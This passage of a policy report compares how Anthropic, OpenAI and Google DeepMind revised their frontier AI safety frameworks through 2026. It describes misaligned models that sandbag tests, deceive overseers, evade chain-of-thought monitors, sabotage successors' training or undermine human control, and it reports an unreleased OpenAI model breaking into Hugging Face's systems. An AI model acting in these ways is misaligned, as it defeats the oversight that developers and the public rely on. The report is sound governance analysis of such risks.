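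Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1 it stated explicitly that it was still free to pause in situations the appendix did not cover. It called this a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had stopped it from pausing. By version 3.4 Anthropic had written that it "would strongly consider" pausing in such situations.

The new sentence stated an intention but created no duty, because a company can always stop its own work. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are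 "willing (or required) to hold it back". The 2023 policy required Anthropic to do so, while the current one mostly leaves the decision to the company.

Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report even when the policy would not otherwise require one. It also requires the Trust to approve the choice of reviewers and Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. This is the clearest strengthening of the policy since February, because a body other than management can now order a review.

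In version 3.3, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons. Under the February version, a model crossed it if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, so that a well-funded team could do the whole job without recruiting one. But the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. Because the new threshold requires more ability but less damage, whether it is harder to reach depends on the model. A model that speeds up an expert team without replacing such a specialist would have counted in February if the weapon was far worse than COVID-19, but would not count now.

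Anthropic's threshold for automated research went through several definitions. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In version 3.1, the threshold was crossed if models could fully replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress ran at twice the rate expected without significant AI help, plausibly because of automation. Version 3.4 added that progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate seen before AI contributed much.

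The change matters in practice if AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down by the same amount. Overall progress would then look normal, and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed unless its models could replace the whole research staff. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend does not show. But the standing duty of outside review and both promises to delay depend on this threshold, so making it harder to reach also postpones them.

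Version 3.4 began requiring Anthropic to disclose, at a high level, each redaction it makes in a public Risk Report. Version 3.0 had promised the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. Under version 3.4, it goes to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a lightly redacted copy.

### How the policy has treated misalignment

In 2023 Anthropic listed two general sources of catastrophe, misuse and autonomy. It included autonomy because methods for steering AI are imperfect, so a system might act against its designers' intentions even if nobody meant any harm. Early signs that a model could replicate itself required ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also guessed that at ASL-4 it would need an affirmative case that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe on their own. It noted that a misaligned model might hide its abilities during a test, an idea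 close to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

In version 2.0, Anthropic made self-replication a checkpoint that led to further testing instead of automatic safeguards, because it had decided that the abilities it first described did not warrant ASL-3. It also moved the affirmative case to the new threshold for automated research. Version 2.1 made the case mandatory once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic then had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

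On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later without the threshold or the duty that came with it.

The replacement was the threshold for sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely, then listed in the table as "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects this situation to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with evidence about its own safety. Anthropic renamed the row "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" some time after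 version 3.1, probably in version 3.3, which made "minor terminology changes".

This threshold seems easier to reach than the old one, since a system needs only "moderate" autonomy, not the ability to replace a researcher. It also carries a lighter duty. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not commit such sabotage, and it expects to meet that standard, but it commits only to describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk.

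So far Anthropic has done much more than the policy requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses misalignment first and spends nearly sixty pages on it before the appendix. The discussion is a chain of numbered claims, for example that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Some of the supporting claims reach only "somewhat unlikely", and in one section Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment. Still, the discussion amounts to an affirmative case, though the report doesn't call it one.

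### The Centre for the Governance of AI's assessment

Williams and Freund examined the rewritten policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, though they wrote in their own names. Their first reaction was rather negative, but it improved as they read more closely.

They thought the loss of the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted more attention from the public, and perhaps from regulators, than publishing a Risk Report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk and then justifies the release. They also regretted that security strong enough to stop theft by states had become a recommendation. Other companies might copy the weaker promises without copying the new reports. And Anthropic would largely be evaluating itself, since it sets the goals,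 judges the progress and chooses what to redact.

However, they pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. They valued the Risk Reports for covering internal models and explaining why the company decided to go ahead, which no other frontier developer did in a structured way. They also found the Roadmap more informative than the old references to ASL-4, which Anthropic had never clearly defined.

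In their main argument, Williams and Freund compared three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the competitor clause to escape it, but that would have given it a reason to claim that its contribution to the danger was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow.

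This argument is persuasive if one accepts that Anthropic would not have paused, and Williams and Freund say they had always thought a pause unlikely. But a promise can change what a company does, and the old policy did so to some extent. Anthropic itself credits it with forcing the development of stronger safeguards. The comparison also leaves out a fourth option, which was to keep a narrower commitment to pause that Anthropic could have honored. Williams and Freund come close to this elsewhere when they suggest that Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level.

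Anthropic's old policy was already conditional, because a footnote allowed it to lower its strong safeguards if competitors were careless. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and will raise them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. When the evidence about competitors is unclear, as it usually will be, the default is now to proceed rather than to hold back, as it was before.

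### Verdicts on the six demands

| Demand | Against the early warnings | Against version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Name extinction or loss of control as the harm | Kept | Added |
| Treat the system's own aims as a danger | Kept | Softened |
| Stop if safety cannot be shown | Softened | Softened, and nearly dropped |
| Put the burden of proof on the developer | Softened | Softened |
| Have outsiders check | Softened | Added |
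| Avoid a race | Softened | Softened |

The policy is strongest in describing the danger. "Existential threats" was added to its definition of harm in 2026, and misalignment has its own threshold. But the duty on misalignment is weaker than in version 1.0, because the policy now requires a report, rather than safeguards, when there are signs of dangerous autonomy.

The commitment to pause is the hardest to classify. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic dropped it, and the unconditional promise of 2023 is certainly gone. Under the definitions used here, the commitment was softened, because Anthropic still promises to delay in two scenarios and has otherwise replaced "we will pause" with "we would strongly consider" pausing. But Anthropic no longer has any duty to pause for models below the automated-research threshold.

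The policy's burden of proof on Anthropic rose and later fell. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to show through expert testing, before releasing an ASL-3 model, that the model would not help anyone cause a catastrophe. Version 2.0 went further by requiring an affirmative case. Anthropic now has to publish a fuller account of its reasoning than it did in 2023, but the policy does not prevent a release if that account is unconvincing.

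Outside checks have grown from almost nothing. In 2023, external audits were part of a sketch for ASL-4. The policy now requires an annual third-party review of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, and an external review of its Risk Reports in some circumstances. The pause letter called for outsiders to audit safety rules routinely, so "softened" is a fair description relative to that demand.

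Anthropic still hopes to avoid a "race to the bottom", and it now promises to try to match better safeguards elsewhere. But in 2023 it ruled out using the danger of other companies' models to excuse the danger of its own. It may now use that danger as a reason to go ahead if the board and the Trust approve.

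## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has revised its policy much less often than Anthropic. It published a "beta" in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy, and version 2 in April 2025. Under the beta, OpenAI would grade how dangerous a model was with its safeguards in place, and the grade determined whether the company could release the model or keep developing it. Version 2 drops this grade, and OpenAI instead decides first whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and then whether the safeguards are good enough.

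### The 2023 rules

OpenAI originally tracked four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It planned to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in all four, both with and without safeguards. For weapons, a model rated medium would help experts make a known weapon, one rated high would let someone who had taken an introductory biology course make one, and one rated critical would let anyone do so.

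Three rules depended on the grades.

- Security. If a model reached high before safeguards, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to harden its defences against theft.
- Release. OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards.
- Development. It could develop further only models that scored high or below with safeguards.

A critical grade before safeguards therefore did not by itself stop development. OpenAI promised that by the time a model reached that level, safeguards would bring its grade back down to high. Without those safeguards, OpenAI could still work on making the model safer, but it would continue improving the model's abilities only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe.

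In a worked example OpenAI included, its staff discover a better way of prompting and forecast that a model will reach the critical risk level in cybersecurity within six months, once training finishes. OpenAI stops training until safeguards can keep the model's risk at the high level, and an outside auditor confirms this before the model reaches critical, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

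A grade with safeguards is hard to interpret for a model that is still in the laboratory. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests lowers its score on a test, but anyone who holds the weights can train it to stop refusing. The security rule addressed theft of the weights, though OpenAI's own security team would judge whether the defences were adequate.

OpenAI also promised to test its models every time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic promised to test at every fourfold increase. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed the shorter interval because one important ability had emerged fully over a fivefold increase, and a risky one might emerge over a smaller increase. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, first praised the beta version of the framework in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, but withdrew most of the praise because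 he feared the thresholds were too high.

### Version 2 and the meaning of "sufficiently minimize"

In 2025 OpenAI kept only the top two risk levels, High and Critical. It said that "low" and "medium" had played no operational part in its work, which is strange because medium had been the highest level at which a model could be released. A High capability is now one that significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical capability is one that creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

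A model with a High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. Staff write a Safeguards Report that describes the safeguards, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards are enough.

If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had specified none in April 2025, so the first Critical model would have triggered a halt. Specifying them would not be enough to resume development, because the framework separately requires Critical models to have sufficient safeguards during development. However, OpenAI writes the standard itself and may do so after the model is finished. OpenAI expected to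 update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so by September 2026, when it judged that its model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

### One model under both rules

Suppose a model can guide someone with basic biology training through making a known pathogen. OpenAI trains it to refuse and adds a monitoring system that detects and bans suspicious users.

Under the 2023 rules, the model scores high before safeguards, and testers then run the same tests on the safeguarded version. If the refusals hold well enough that only experts get useful help, the score falls to medium and OpenAI can release the model. Otherwise, the score stays high. The monitoring system makes little difference to the result, because banning someone doesn't change the answer the model has already given. OpenAI accepted in 2023 that limiting access to trusted users might count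 as a safeguard, but rerunning the tests would not measure that either, and in 2025 the company called the method "flawed".

Under version 2, a model with High capability keeps that rating regardless of its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether anyone is likely to cause severe harm with it. The group can now take monitoring into account, so it could approve a model that sometimes gives dangerous help if it believes OpenAI would catch the user in time. The 2023 rules would probably have blocked that release. However, they would have passed a model that refused every question in the tests, whereas version 2 calls for an argument that the safeguards cover every plausible known route to severe harm.

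Neither rule is always stricter than the other. The old one was based on what a model could do with its safeguards in place, while the new one is based on what people, or the model itself, would probably do with that ability.

If OpenAI trained the model further and it could then help an expert design a highly dangerous new pathogen, the model would be Critical under both versions. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could have continued developing it if safeguards brought the score down to High. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI had to halt development, at least until it had written its Critical standard, so version 2 was stricter in this case.

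OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as minimising a risk sufficiently. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman found the new structure more sensible, but complained that OpenAI rarely indicated how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". His complaint is fair, because OpenAI calls the framework's long tables of possible safeguards and tests illustrative and sets no pass mark. The beta had no pass marks either, and its sample scorecard had "X%" in place of numbers, but it did grade models, so an outsider could at least have asked what grade a model received.

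Zvi Mowshowitz had warned in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that a company can satisfy a list of safety requirements without honouring their spirit. Replacing scores with judgement makes such evasion harder, but it also makes it harder to show that OpenAI has broken its rules.

### How the list of dangers changed

| Danger tracked in 2023 | Treatment in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Still tracked. Critical now requires exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems", not for all software |
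| Biological and chemical weapons | Still tracked, with fewer ways to reach each level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category |
| Persuasion | Removed |
| Automated AI research, under autonomy | Tracked separately as self-improvement, with a higher Critical threshold |
| Surviving and replicating, under autonomy | Research category |
| Acting alone over long tasks, under autonomy | Research category |
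| Stealing its own weights, under autonomy | No threshold of its own |

A research category is a danger that OpenAI studies without setting a threshold that would block a release. The company promises to work out how the harm might happen, develop tests and publish summaries where feasible. In 2025 it added sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately performs differently on a test than in real use. Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and planting flaws in safety code.

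OpenAI moved nuclear weapons because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and because building a bomb takes scarce material and equipment, not just information. Those are good reasons to leave much of the testing to governments. It moved replication and long-range autonomy because it judged that its account of how they would cause harm was not "sufficiently mature", and a tracked danger has to be measurable. This is more troubling, because it means a danger can get weaker rules when nobody understands it well, and the early warnings were largely about dangers that people would understand too late.

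Self-improvement, by contrast, became its own category, but with a much higher threshold. In 2023 a model was critical if it could do AI research entirely on its own, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power that training needs. In 2025 it had to be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is progress equal to the step from its o1 model to o3 every four weeks. After three months at that pace, the company would have taken about three such steps. OpenAI acknowledges that this second test is a lagging indicator, so timely warning depends on recognising the superhuman researcher.

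The beta also warned that a model able to do research by itself could set off an "intelligence explosion", which a footnote defined as a runaway cycle of self-improvement that people might be unable to anticipate or react to. Version 2 doesn't use the phrase, but it describes much the same danger and is more explicit about losing control. It warns that faster research could overwhelm OpenAI's oversight and create "risks to maintaining human control of the AI system itself".

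### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The 2023 framework rated a model high in persuasion, one level below critical, if it could match a "country-wide change agent", someone able to sway a whole nation. The persuasion category also included tests for deception and social engineering.

OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. These measures deal with misuse that is already happening, but they do not set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold back a model. OpenAI says persuasion does not meet its five criteria for tracking, but does not specify which it fails.

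Mowshowitz argued that society could not cope with persuasion at the old critical level even with advance warning, and that a preparedness policy exists to track risks long before they become problems. He also put OpenAI's argument to its own model o3, which called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a research category. o3's opinion deserves little weight, but the recommendation is sensible because OpenAI created research categories for dangers it could not yet measure well, and persuasion could have gone there even if it fell short of full tracking. A related risk, harmful manipulation, returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's separate document on legal compliance.

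### Misalignment, and the one threshold that triggers safeguards

The beta framework's rules addressed alignment in one sentence, which required OpenAI to have "dependable evidence" that a model rated critical before safeguards would not start critical-level tasks unless someone told it to. AI Lab Watch called that sentence "extremely frustrating". OpenAI did not explain what would count as evidence, and it did not require any for models rated high.

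Version 2 treats a misaligned model as one of the two main ways a severe harm could happen, the other being a malicious user. OpenAI can argue that a model is safe in one or more of five ways:

- it cannot carry out the harmful task alone;
- its values hold up in new situations;
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm;
- people or other AI systems would catch it in the act;
- it lacks the access it would need.

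Bostrom's treacherous turn weakens some of these arguments more than others. The evidence that a model has good values includes few signs of deception, but a model that deceives well would also show few signs. OpenAI's suggested test of oversight doesn't depend on the real model showing its true aims, because staff train a deliberately hostile agent and see whether the monitors detect it.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment at only one threshold, High capability in cybersecurity, and only for large-scale use inside the company. It reasons that a model that hacks well and can act alone for long periods might break out of its test environment or disable monitoring, which would leave OpenAI unable to manage any other risk. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. A model that reaches High in self-improvement, by helping every OpenAI researcher as much as a good research engineer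 would, triggers only security controls. Such a model might be able to tamper with the training of its successors using access that OpenAI gave it, without hacking anything. Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers that case.

In its research category on long-range autonomy, OpenAI suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with High or Critical capability in any tracked category. It lists this as a "potential response", so it is not yet a requirement.

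### The competitor clause

The beta had no competitor clause. Section 4.3 of version 2 introduced one, six months after Anthropic had done the same. It applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements for that kind of danger, on three conditions:

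- it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

If a rival released a model that gives anyone instructions for making a pathogen, OpenAI could argue that its own strictest filters no longer prevent much, because terrorists would use the rival's model. It could then relax those filters, though not to the rival's level.

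The third condition is better than it looks. If two companies both had this clause, neither could undercut the other, because each would have to stay the safer of the two. But if a careless company had no such rule, the minimum for everyone else would be only slightly safer than that company's practices. OpenAI also makes the first judgement itself, when it would have a commercial reason to find that the extra risk is small.

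Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. None of the three conditions applies to this judgment, so a release could depend partly on a rival's poor safeguards without OpenAI invoking the clause or telling the public.

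### Who can overrule the Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which can include accepting any remaining risk. Management can even decide without the group, because both texts say it has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors may reverse the decision.

These powers hardly changed between versions, but the checks on them loosened a little. Under the 2023 version, management was to consult the board when appointing the group's members, and the board would receive documents automatically. Version 2 does not mention that consultation, and it gives a board committee "visibility" and the power to demand reports.

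Other duties changed more.

- Testing. OpenAI replaced tests at every doubling of effective compute with tests before deployment, plus a check during development if its forecasts justify one.
- Specially trained versions. The beta promised tests on models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Version 2 calls for a version that rarely refuses, and mentions fine-tuning as something to do if OpenAI will release the weights. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported criticism from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the company had reduced its commitments on this point.
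- Outside audits. In 2023 independent auditors "will" check the test results. In 2025 OpenAI will bring in outside testers if it thinks a release warrants it and when they are "available and feasible".
- Safety drills. OpenAI had planned emergency exercises at least once a year, but "deprioritized" them in favour of continuously attacking its own safeguards.
- Staff. The beta gave a dedicated Preparedness team the job of sending monthly risk reports to management and the board. Version 2 assigns no duties to that team by name. This matters because, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026. OpenAI disputes that and maintains that the team still exists.

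OpenAI also added duties. For major releases, it now promises to publish what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. Models with High capability require regular security audits by outsiders.

Among its reasons for the overhaul, OpenAI said that its models would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, so it had to plan real safeguards instead of relying on the models' limitations. It also said that it was releasing models more often, so it needed automated tests that staff could run quickly. The second reason explains much of the change in testing, but a fixed rule about testing would be most useful when releases are frequent.

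### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach than its current framework. Constantin reported this as a rewrite, while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used the milder word "evolve". One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra had shown signs of reaching the Critical level.

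No new version seems to have appeared by early December. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, explains how the company handles risk from research to release.

The announcements give some idea of what a third version might contain. Version 2 mostly applies when OpenAI is about to deploy a model, whether to customers or to its own staff. Since the summer, the company has also required monitoring during reinforcement learning, when a model learns from rewards, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and is using tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

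OpenAI's September proposal goes further, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in the aviation and nuclear industries. Such a requirement, if OpenAI made it binding, would come closer to the pause letter's burden of proof than anything in either version of the framework, but for now OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

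### Verdicts on the six demands

These verdicts apply to version 2.

| Demand | Against the early warnings | Against the 2023 beta |
|---|---|---|
| Name extinction or loss of control as the harm | Softened | Softened |
| Treat the system's own aims as a danger | Softened | Added, but softened on self-replication |
| Stop if safety cannot be shown | Softened | Softened |
| Put the burden of proof on the developer | Softened | Kept |
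| Have outsiders check | Softened | Softened |
| Avoid a race | Softened | Softened |

The second row has two verdicts because OpenAI downgraded self-replication in the same revision that introduced its first detailed rules on misalignment. On balance, the policy improved here, since the beta called for evidence of alignment only at the critical level.

The duty to stop is not clearly stronger or weaker than it was. The instruction to halt at Critical is firmer than anything in the beta, but the competitor clause now allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards whose absence would require it to stop. The burden of proof is about the same. OpenAI has to write a fuller argument than before, but it has not defined the standard that argument must meet.

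OpenAI now allows more outside checking than its policy requires. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Version 2 of the framework does not require OpenAI to continue the pilot.

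## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the policies of later adopters

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy and five after OpenAI's. Version 2.0 followed in February 2025, version 3.0 in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*). The first version had almost nothing on misalignment, while the current one has binding rules about it. Over the same period, Google weakened and then deleted its sentence about putting a model on hold.

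### How a Critical Capability Level works

To set a Critical Capability Level, Google's staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need. In version 1.0, for example, Google reasoned that a lack of knowledge keeps amateurs from obtaining or using many dangerous pathogens. A model therefore reached the level if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat.

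Models can improve between tests, so Google also sets an alert threshold a little below each level. In 2024 it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In version 2.0, Google dropped both numbers and said only that it intended to test its strongest models "regularly". Under version 3.1, it tests a new model before the first external release and tests later versions if they are materially more capable.

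Some of the levels have become vaguer too. In 2024, a model reached the first level for AI research if it could greatly accelerate work at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 changed the example to doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, and covered models that had done this or could do it. Since version 3.0, the level has included no number and has applied only to models already used to speed up AI development. Google would therefore learn that a model had reached the level only after the acceleration had begun, unless the alert threshold provided an earlier warning.

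The biological levels changed in a similar way. In version 3.0, Google replaced version 2.0's "mass casualty event" with the vaguer "severe scale". Version 1.0 also had a separate level for helping experts develop novel biological threats, which later versions omit.

### How misalignment entered the framework

| Version | Where misalignment appears | How Google describes it | What Google would do |
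|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | List of future work | "Systems acting adversarially against humans" | Perhaps add new tests and controls later |
| 2.0 | Exploratory section on "deceptive alignment" | AI systems that "purposefully undermine human control" | Monitor the model's reasoning, and research what to do when that fails |
| 3.0 | Section of its own, "illustrative only" | Agents that are "potentially misaligned and can become difficult to control" | Monitoring "may be applied" in high-stakes internal uses |
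| 3.1 | Merged with AI research | "We cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | Assess the risk periodically, and add safeguards if it is unacceptable |

Version 1.0 had a level for autonomy, which a model reached if it could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. But Google classified this as a misuse risk, so it was mainly worried about people directing such a model.

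In version 2.0 Google removed the autonomy level and said that its new section on deceptive alignment covered most of the danger. It gave no opinion on how likely deceptive alignment was, but defined two levels of instrumental reasoning, or reasoning about how to reach a goal. At level 1, a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google could not rule out the model undermining human control. Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At level 2, Google could not rule out the danger even with the monitor running. It had no remedy and wrote that it was researching one.

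This approach addresses the risk of Bostrom's treacherous turn. Google proposed a safety case that would hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". A Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, describes tests that could support such a case. If a model cannot work out how people are using it or how to get around oversight, it very likely cannot deceive its developers, whatever its aims. Once models show these abilities in the tests, that argument no longer works, and the safety case depends entirely on the monitor.

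Version 3.0 gave misalignment its own section. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the new version, described models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations", which is almost exactly what loss of control means in this report. The new section was weaker than the one it replaced. In version 2.0 Google believed monitoring was "an effective mitigation" at level 1, but in version 3.0 it called monitoring "one possible mitigation". Google also dropped the proposal for safety cases on deceptive alignment and attached no criteria for acceptable risk to either level. A footnote left misalignment out of the list of risk domains "because of its exploratory nature".

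However, version 3.0 strengthened the rules on models that speed up AI research. Google had previously treated these models as a misuse risk, because a thief could use one to build something worse. It now added that they might be better at undermining human control, and that developers would be tempted to rely on them heavily. A model that reached one of the framework's capability levels for AI research needed an approved safety case before large-scale internal use. So most of version 3.0's binding protection against misalignment was in the section on AI research.

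### What the merger removed

Version 3.1 combined the two subjects. Google kept the old level 1 almost word for word but renamed it the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level. Tracked Capability Levels are the framework's lower tier, and the only other one covers weapons. It differs from the corresponding Critical Capability Level mainly in the size of the harm.

The merger added binding duties on misalignment and removed none, because version 3.0 had none outside its rules on AI research. When a model reaches the new level, Google "will carry out" periodic assessments of the misalignment risk, including the risk from sensitive internal uses. If Google finds the internal risk unacceptable without more safeguards, it will apply them.

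But level 2 disappeared, along with the acknowledgement that Google had no remedy for it. Under version 3.0, a model that could hide its plans from the monitor but was no better at AI research than its predecessors would have reached a Critical Capability Level, though only an illustrative one. Under version 3.1, the same model stays in the lower tier, where Google has to assess the risk but does not have to produce a safety case. Google may also accept the risk if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. That judgement would probably rest at least partly on how the model has behaved, which is evidence that version 2.0 had tried to avoid relying on.

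The new level is also hard to apply. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote in a personal capacity, calls the definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests Google would use. The published tests of stealth and situational awareness are the obvious candidates, but the framework does not commit Google to using them or set a pass mark.

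Google merged the risks from AI research and from loss of control into one subject, but its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still assesses them separately under the heading "Loss of Control". The report also includes an alignment assessment. Its language is plainer than that of Google's policy, which does not use the term "loss of control".

### Safety cases and harmful manipulation

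Version 1.0 listed a safety case as one of several illustrative options. Version 2.0 required one for any model that reached a misuse level, and the responsible body inside the company had to approve the safety case before general release. Version 3.0 extended the requirement to all external releases of such models.

Version 3.1 changed the rule for internal use to cover "high-risk" deployments, such as building Google's security infrastructure or automating AI research, instead of "large scale" ones. This seems an improvement, since a few copies of a model with access to security systems could do more damage than thousands that summarise emails. Google may now also skip the full capability assessment for low-risk external releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

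It is now harder to tell who makes these judgements. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might approve a response plan. Later versions refer to "the appropriate governance function", and the reviewer of version 3.1 complains that readers cannot tell who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Anthropic and OpenAI at least name the people or bodies that decide. Unlike those two companies, Google does not seem to have written a separate document for legal compliance, which the reviewer tentatively welcomes.

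Version 3.0 also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls both this level and the misalignment levels in the same version exploratory, but it applied its ordinary release conditions to manipulation but not to misalignment. Evidently, it could write binding rules for a danger it did not yet understand well.

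### Whether any version contains a duty to stop

Version 1.0 came closest to a commitment to pause. If a model triggered the early tests before the right safeguards were ready, Google "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Under either option, Google had to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security and that no such model was deployed without appropriate safeguards, which limited the leeway the second option gave it.

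In version 2.0, a pause became only a possibility. If the available safeguards might not be enough, Google's response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Version 3.0 omitted that sentence and listed conditions under which a model's risk counts as acceptable, introducing them with "if, for example". Version 3.1 made the conditions firmer by removing "for example".

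The framework still includes a duty not to release a model that has reached a critical level until Google has judged the remaining risk acceptable. It says that external deployments "take place only after" this judgment, which is about as strong as the framework's language gets. In September 2026 Google temporarily withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, as reported in Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

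The rules for development are much looser. The framework requires safeguards against misuse or misalignment only for deployment, not for "further development". It does require security during development, but Google can accept a lower level than it recommends. For example, version 3.1 recommends Security Level 4, on a scale taken from the research organisation RAND, for a model that can do all the work of one of Google's AI research teams. If Google has reached only level 3 and its rivals protect similar models no better, it can decide that level 3 is adequate and continue training.

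Elsewhere the framework commits Google to procedures more than to results. Google "will" assess models and review safeguards, and it involves outside experts "as needed". If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the most alarming situation the framework describes, Google only "aim[s] to share" relevant information with governments.

### Security that depends on the rest of the industry

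In version 2.0, Google wrote that its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This unusually broad condition could have excused Google from almost any commitment in the framework. Google removed the condition in version 3.0 but kept the reasoning that some safeguards reduce the risk to society effectively only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

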